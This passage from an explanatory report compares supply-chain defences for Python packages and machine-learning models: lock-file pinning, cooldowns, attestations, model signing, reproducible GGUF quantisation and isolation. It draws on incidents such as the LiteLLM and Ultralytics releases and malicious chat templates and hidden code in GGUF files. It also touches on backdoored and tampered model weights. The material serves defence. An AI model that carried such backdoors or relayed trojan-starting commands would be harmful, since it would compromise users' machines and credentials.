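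MOAT might do as well or better on a hub. It raised no false alarms in about 78,000 files, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.004%, or at most about 40 false alarms in a million files. But the hub's operators would have to load every file in isolation with the right libraries installed, and they would still not know how many attacks MOAT had missed.

False alarms are much easier to manage for a company that checks only the models it plans to use. If it scans 200 pickle models a year, DITTO would raise one or two false alarms and PickleScan about 50. An engineer can investigate one or two warnings properly, but is likely to start dismissing them if they come every week.

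## Pinning, delay and signatures

A scanner can stop an attack only if it recognises the malicious code. Several other defences do not depend on recognising it, so they can work even against an attack that nobody has seen before. Developers can refuse any file that differs from the one they tested, wait before accepting a new release, check who published it, or load it where it can do little damage. However, the recent incidents reveal gaps in each of these defences.

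### Pinning a package by its hash

Pinning a version, as in `litellm==1.106.2`, stops pip from moving to a newer release, but pip will still accept any file that a registry offers under that name and version. Pinning the file itself also requires its hash. Commands such as `uv lock` and `pip-compile --generate-hashes` write a lock file with a hash for every package, including transitive dependencies. At each later installation, the package manager hashes the downloaded file and stops if the result differs from the hash in the lock file. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` does not give this protection, because it records only names and versions.

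A hash in the lock file ensures that users get the same file as the lock file's author, even if someone else now controls the project. It doesn't guarantee that the file was harmless. Someone who created a lock file while LiteLLM 1.107.0 was on PyPI would have recorded the malicious file's hash, and a company mirror could have kept supplying that file after PyPI removed it.

Anyone who already had a lock file and did not update it was safe from the malicious Ultralytics and LiteLLM packages. Checking a hash would also have stopped the fake torchtriton package, which had the same name as the real one but different contents. But its victims were using nightly builds to get the latest changes, so they would have needed a new lock file every day.

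Container images also need to be pinned, by digest rather than by tag. A publisher can move a tag such as `latest` from one image to another, while a digest is a hash of the image itself. In March, the pinned packages inside LiteLLM's official Docker image protected its users, but in October the attacker published malicious images as well. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) lists four tags that pointed to them, including `latest` and `main-stable`. Users who had pinned the digest of a clean image would have kept that image.

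### Pinning a model's revision

Users can likewise pin a model by giving `from_pretrained` a commit identifier as the revision. Git calculates this identifier from the files and their history, so an attacker who takes over the owner's account can add commits but cannot change the files that an old identifier refers to. Pinning also protects against the reuse of abandoned account names. If a stranger recreates `oldlab/summariser`, the new repository does not contain the old commit, so the download fails.

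Pinning a model to a commit gives slightly weaker protection than a lock file. pip checks a package's hash on the user's own machine, whereas a user who requests a commit normally relies on the hub to return the right files. A user who wants an independent check also has to record the hashes of the weight files.

Pinning a model's revision can also leave parts of it unpinned. If the configuration refers to Python files in another repository, those files need their own pin, which is set with `code_revision` in the transformers library. An adapter's base model needs a separate pin too. Pinning fixes the version of a repository's code but does not give it permission to run, which is a separate setting. Siddiq and colleagues found that developers often confuse the two and believe that setting one takes care of the other.

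The attacker replaced the harmless chat templates of the two Mir2k models on 26 November, so the effect of pinning depended on which commit a user pinned. A script that requested an earlier commit would have kept receiving the harmless template. The trojan would still have been on the disk, but the model would not have given the user the command that started it. A user who pinned the newest commit that evening would have kept the malicious template. Pinning would have made no difference to people who downloaded the file once by hand, since their copy could not change.

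GGUF files hold the template and the weights together, so correcting one line of the template changes the hash of a file that may be many gigabytes. A user cannot tell from the hash alone whether the weights have changed too. ThreatRoundup advises teams to review a template once and supply their own copy when they start the model, instead of using the one in the file.

### Waiting before installing a new release

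Pinned software eventually needs updates, and the riskiest time to install one is just after its release. A cooldown makes the package manager ignore releases younger than a chosen age. In uv, an alternative to pip, the setting is `exclude-newer`. In pip, it is `uploaded-prior-to`, and PyPI announced that from pip 26.1 users could set it to a period such as three days instead of a fixed date.

Waiting before adopting a new package release is a practice older than the recent attacks. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, trace it to 2019, when the update tool Renovate added a delay because npm lets publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours, which could break software that already depended on it. Security became the main reason for these delays, or cooldowns, in 2025 and 2026, when npm, uv and several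 other package managers added them.

A three-day delay before installing new releases would have outlasted all the malicious LiteLLM and Ultralytics releases on PyPI, since the longest-lived, from Ultralytics, was available for about 12 hours. The same delay would have ended while the false torchtriton package was still reaching users, but a seven-day delay would have been long enough.

A cooldown helps only if somebody finds the malware before it ends. It would not have stopped the credential-stealing package that stayed on PyPI for more than three years. Users were able to report the malicious LiteLLM release in March because they had installed it without waiting. If everyone adopted a three-day cooldown, such reports would come later or not at all. Researchers can still scan new uploads without installing them on a working machine, but the defence relies more on those researchers as more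 users adopt cooldowns.

Cooldowns also delay fixes. PyPI recommends combining them with a tool that checks for known vulnerabilities, and notes that Renovate and GitHub's update tool Dependabot skip the delay for security updates by default. A few days' delay is short compared with the months many users took to install the fix for the transformers flaw, but it could matter if attackers were already exploiting a flaw.

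Few projects had set a cooldown by the spring of 2026. Among the 10,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, Tanaka and colleagues found 1,462 that were active and had a valid Dependabot configuration. Only 135 (9%) adopted Dependabot's cooldown in the first ten months. Most adopters chose a single delay for everything, usually seven days, though one repository misspelled the setting and so had no delay. The team could establish the reasons for 92 adoptions, and security was a motive in 83. Many projects acted because a configuration-checking tool had warned them.

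These figures cover popular projects that already manage their dependencies with some care, so the share among all software is probably lower. Dependabot's cooldown applies only to the updates that Dependabot proposes. A build script that runs an unpinned `pip install` still gets the newest release unless pip has its own cooldown.

Model hubs have no widely used equivalent, but users can apply the rule themselves by choosing a commit at least a few days old. They have to check the age of the commit, not the repository. ThreatRoundup reports that the Mir2k account created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected soon. Any files added to these later would have been in repositories that looked well established.

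For the Mir2k templates, a three-day wait would have been just long enough, since Hugging Face had disabled the models by 29 November. That was partly luck, because Düzgün scanned the whole hub on the day the attacker changed the templates. The fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency began appearing in September, but Pluto Security did not report them until October, so a short wait would not have helped much. A short wait also offers little protection against a trained-in backdoor, which may give nobody a reason to report the model.

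### Trusted publishing and attestations on PyPI

An attestation lets users check where a release came from, whatever its age. PyPI builds this on Trusted Publishing. For a project on GitHub, a release goes through these steps:

1. The workflow obtains a short-lived statement from GitHub that names the repository and the workflow.
2. PyPI compares the statement with the publisher that the project's maintainers registered. If they match, it issues a token that soon expires.
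3. The workflow signs the hash of each package file. Sigstore, a public signing service, issues a short-lived certificate that links the signature to the workflow.
4. The workflow uploads the files and signatures, and PyPI checks them and publishes the attestations beside the files.

A valid attestation guarantees that the file came from the named workflow and that nobody has changed it since. The workflow may still have built the wrong source code, or someone other than the real maintainers may have started or approved it.

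The direct uploads of Ultralytics on 7 December 2024 had no attestation, so a user who required one would have rejected them. The same requirement would have blocked LiteLLM's malicious releases in March 2026 if the project had already been using Trusted Publishing. LiteLLM and telnyx both adopted it afterwards.

By October, LiteLLM had the recommended system in place, but its genuine pipeline still signed the attacker's release. KIberblick reports that the code came from a repository owned by `Berri-AI` instead of `BerriAI`. A more detailed attestation that recorded the source repository might have exposed the attack, but only if users or their tools had compared the owner's name with the correct one.

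PyPI also recommends making somebody approve each release. In October, according to Wang, the attacker gave that approval with a second engineer's stolen token.

| Attack | Existing lock file with hashes | Three-day cooldown | Requiring the project's usual attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | Blocks it, but also blocks new nightly builds | Helps only for the first three days | PyPI did not yet offer attestations |
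| Ultralytics, 4–5 December 2024 | Blocks it | Blocks it | Fails, because the workflow built the release |
| Ultralytics, 7 December 2024 | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Blocks it | Blocks it | Would have blocked it, but LiteLLM had none |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Blocks it | Blocks it | Fails, because the pipeline built the release |

In these five cases, pinning and waiting did better than signatures, partly because all five were attacks on new releases that people discovered within days. Those two measures work best under such conditions.

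### Signing a model

The closest counterpart for models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format published in June 2025 by the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. The publisher's software hashes every file in the model, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer, and signs a list of the hashes. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model does not change. To verify the model, the user's software checks the signature, computes the hashes again and compares them with the list.

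A user has to know whose signature to expect, so the command that verifies Sigstore signatures requires the publisher's identity. Without this check, the owner of the fake OpenAI repository could have signed the fake model under another name and produced a valid signature.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim links a model to a particular hash. A provenance claim also describes the process and inputs that produced the model, while a property claim might record the model's score on a test. When CoSAI wrote the paper, the OMS software handled only integrity claims, with signed provenance planned for later. CoSAI acknowledges that a signature does not guarantee that a model performs well or fairly. A signature also does not rule out a trained-in backdoor, since a publisher may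 unknowingly sign a poisoned model.

Signing is most useful against stolen Hugging Face tokens like those Lasso found. An attacker with such a token could replace a model's weights, but could not sign them as the publisher without the publisher's signing key or identity. Unlike a pinned commit, a signature also lets users accept genuine new versions. Signing eliminates the risk of a hub altering a model only for users who verify the signature and know which identity should have signed the model, though CoSAI calls the risk "completely eliminated".

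CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could change the weights before publication, and verifying it just before loading, in case somebody has altered the downloaded copy. Both steps are harder for models than for packages because models are larger. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that the files can exceed a terabyte and that every transformation of a model requires new hashes and a new signature. It proposes computing them on the graphics processor and rechecking only the parts that have changed.

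Only a few publishers are known to sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs Granite models but describes the feature as experimental. To verify a Granite model, the user has to download all the weight files, make sure nobody has added or removed anything, install the signing library and give the IBM address that should appear in the signature. Few people are likely to do this by hand for every model.

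A hub could sign models on their developers' behalf. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, which signs each model during upload with the identity of the uploader's account. The hub then checks the signature and shows the result, and a public log records every signing. This would make signatures common, but it ties them to the account. A thief who took over a laboratory's Kaggle account could upload an altered model with a valid signature in the laboratory's name, much as the attacker did with LiteLLM's pipeline.

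A publisher who keeps a separate signing key avoids that problem but has to protect the key. CoSAI warns that long-lived keys can leak and gives the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, as an example. But in that attack the intruders put their code into the company's build system, and SolarWinds signed the result itself. The attack is a better example of the weakness LiteLLM had in October, which short-lived certificates do not remove.

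### Signatures and quantised copies

Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantised GGUF copy, often made by a third party, rather than the files that the original laboratory might sign. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined whether outsiders could check that such a copy comes from the original.

The maker of the quantised copy could sign it, but the signature would prove only who made it, and a dishonest maker could sign a backdoored copy. To show that the copy is faithful, somebody has to repeat the quantisation and get exactly the same file. Programmers already check ordinary software by rebuilding it, and over 96% of the packages in one version of the Debian operating system can be rebuilt byte for byte.

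Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained usable files. For 148 of them, the source weights and any calibration data were available. But none recorded all the conditions under which the maker had built the file, and the GGUF format has no field for them.

The missing details can be very small. For example, a compiler may combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds once instead of twice. This can slightly change the scale that the quantising program chooses for a block of weights, which changes the bytes in the file. In a trial with four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main four-bit files from the published information alone. After they worked out the compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each table of weights, they exactly reproduced seven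 of eight files on one common type of processor and five on another.

The score of 0 out of 198 means that the makers had not recorded enough, not that these files could never be checked. One compiler setting made the output identical on all the platforms tested, with almost no loss of quality, but it is not the default. Until makers use it or record what they did, a small difference between two copies could be either tampering or a harmless effect of the build. Liu and Tsai estimate that scattered tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could go unnoticed among these harmless differences. Exact reproduction would make such tampering detectable, but it would also reproduce any backdoor in the original weights.

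### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a list of the components in a piece of software. A company can use it to check quickly whether it has a component that has turned out to be malicious, although the list does not block anything. After the October attack, a company with such lists could have searched them for LiteLLM 1.107.0. The alternative, checking each machine, was risky because the malware ran whenever Python started. KIberblick warns that running pip to look up the installed version would have started it again.

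SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats for bills of materials, now cover models too. A model's bill of materials can name its base model, datasets and libraries, which would help users find descendants of a model with a known backdoor. But its accuracy depends on what publishers provide, and most models on Hugging Face do not even name their base model. Sharif points out in a proposal for an internet standard that both formats record a model's ancestry without any cryptographic check. Signing the bill of materials would show who wrote it and that nobody has altered it, but the publisher could still have left out or misstated a component.

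### Allowing only data

An organisation can also allow its systems to load only formats that cannot contain instructions. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule that a company might enforce alongside signature checks. Such a ban does not require anyone to judge individual files, and it would have blocked the malicious pickles found in 2025 and 2026 without a scanner or a restricted loader.

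The rule has to cover the whole repository to be effective. It should block repository code as well as pickle, and require chat templates to be replaced or reviewed, even for safetensors models. For GGUF, Düzgün's tool gguf-radar can rebuild a file, keeping the weights but dropping any bytes the format does not account for. This removes a hidden program like Mir2k's even if no one has recognised it as malware.

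The rule makes work harder for people who need models that break it. They can convert a pickle to safetensors, but somebody has to load the pickle once to do so. Models with new architectures are more difficult. Siddiq and colleagues found that developers copied repositories, edited model files by hand and patched code to avoid running repository code. Some instead asked library maintainers to add support for the model. Hand-edited copies are also risky because they no longer receive the original's corrections.

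Packages can follow this approach only partly. The pip option `--only-binary :all:` excludes source distributions, so no build script runs during installation, but the package's code still runs when a program imports it.

### Loading in isolation

The remaining option is to run the component where it can do little harm, such as in a container or virtual machine with no credentials, no access to other files and no network connection. Malicious code can still run there, but if the isolation holds, it cannot reach valuable data or send anything out.

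Isolation works well for a model that only turns input into output, because such a model needs neither passwords nor the internet once its files are on the machine. The fake Llama model of November 2026 searched its container for credentials and sent them to Hugging Face, so a container without secrets or outgoing connections would have prevented the theft. Isolation is also a reasonable way to convert pickles. A company can load the file in a disposable machine, save the weights as safetensors, and pass only the new file to its other systems.

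Software like LiteLLM is harder to isolate because its purpose is to hold keys and contact outside services. Running it on its own machine would still have limited the damage in October. According to KIberblick, the malware also collected SSH keys, browser passwords and cloud credentials from the whole computer. On a separate machine it would have found fewer of these, though it would still have reached the keys in LiteLLM's own database.

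Coding agents are difficult to isolate for a similar reason: they are useful largely because they can run commands and change files. ThreatRoundup suggests giving them a disposable virtual machine without the user's real accounts. The user then has to move code in and out of it and decide which services the agent may contact. Siddiq and colleagues also list sandboxing as one reason models with repository code fail to load properly, so a team may be tempted to weaken the isolation to get a model working. Isolation also does not protect anyone from a model's answers, such as a backdoored classification or a command that the user copies to another computer.

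| Defence | Support for packages | Support for models | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning | Lock files with hashes, image digests | A commit identifier as the revision | Keeps a component that was already malicious, and holds back fixes |
| Cooldown | Settings in pip, uv, npm and Dependabot | No common setting, but users can choose an older commit | Malware that nobody finds during the wait |
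| Trusted publishing | Available on PyPI | No common equivalent, and stolen access tokens remain a risk | An attacker who controls the workflow or its source |
| Attestations and signatures | PyPI attestations | OMS, used by NVIDIA and experimentally by IBM and Kaggle | Malicious files signed by a genuine publisher, unsigned copies, and users who do not verify |
| Bill of materials | SPDX and CycloneDX | The same formats, with fields for models | Incomplete or false entries |
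| Data-only formats | Only a ban on code during installation | Safetensors, with repository code refused | Chat templates, flaws in loaders and trained-in backdoors |
| Isolated loading | Possible, but many packages need credentials or a network | Practical for plain models, harder for agents | Harmful answers and flaws in the isolation |
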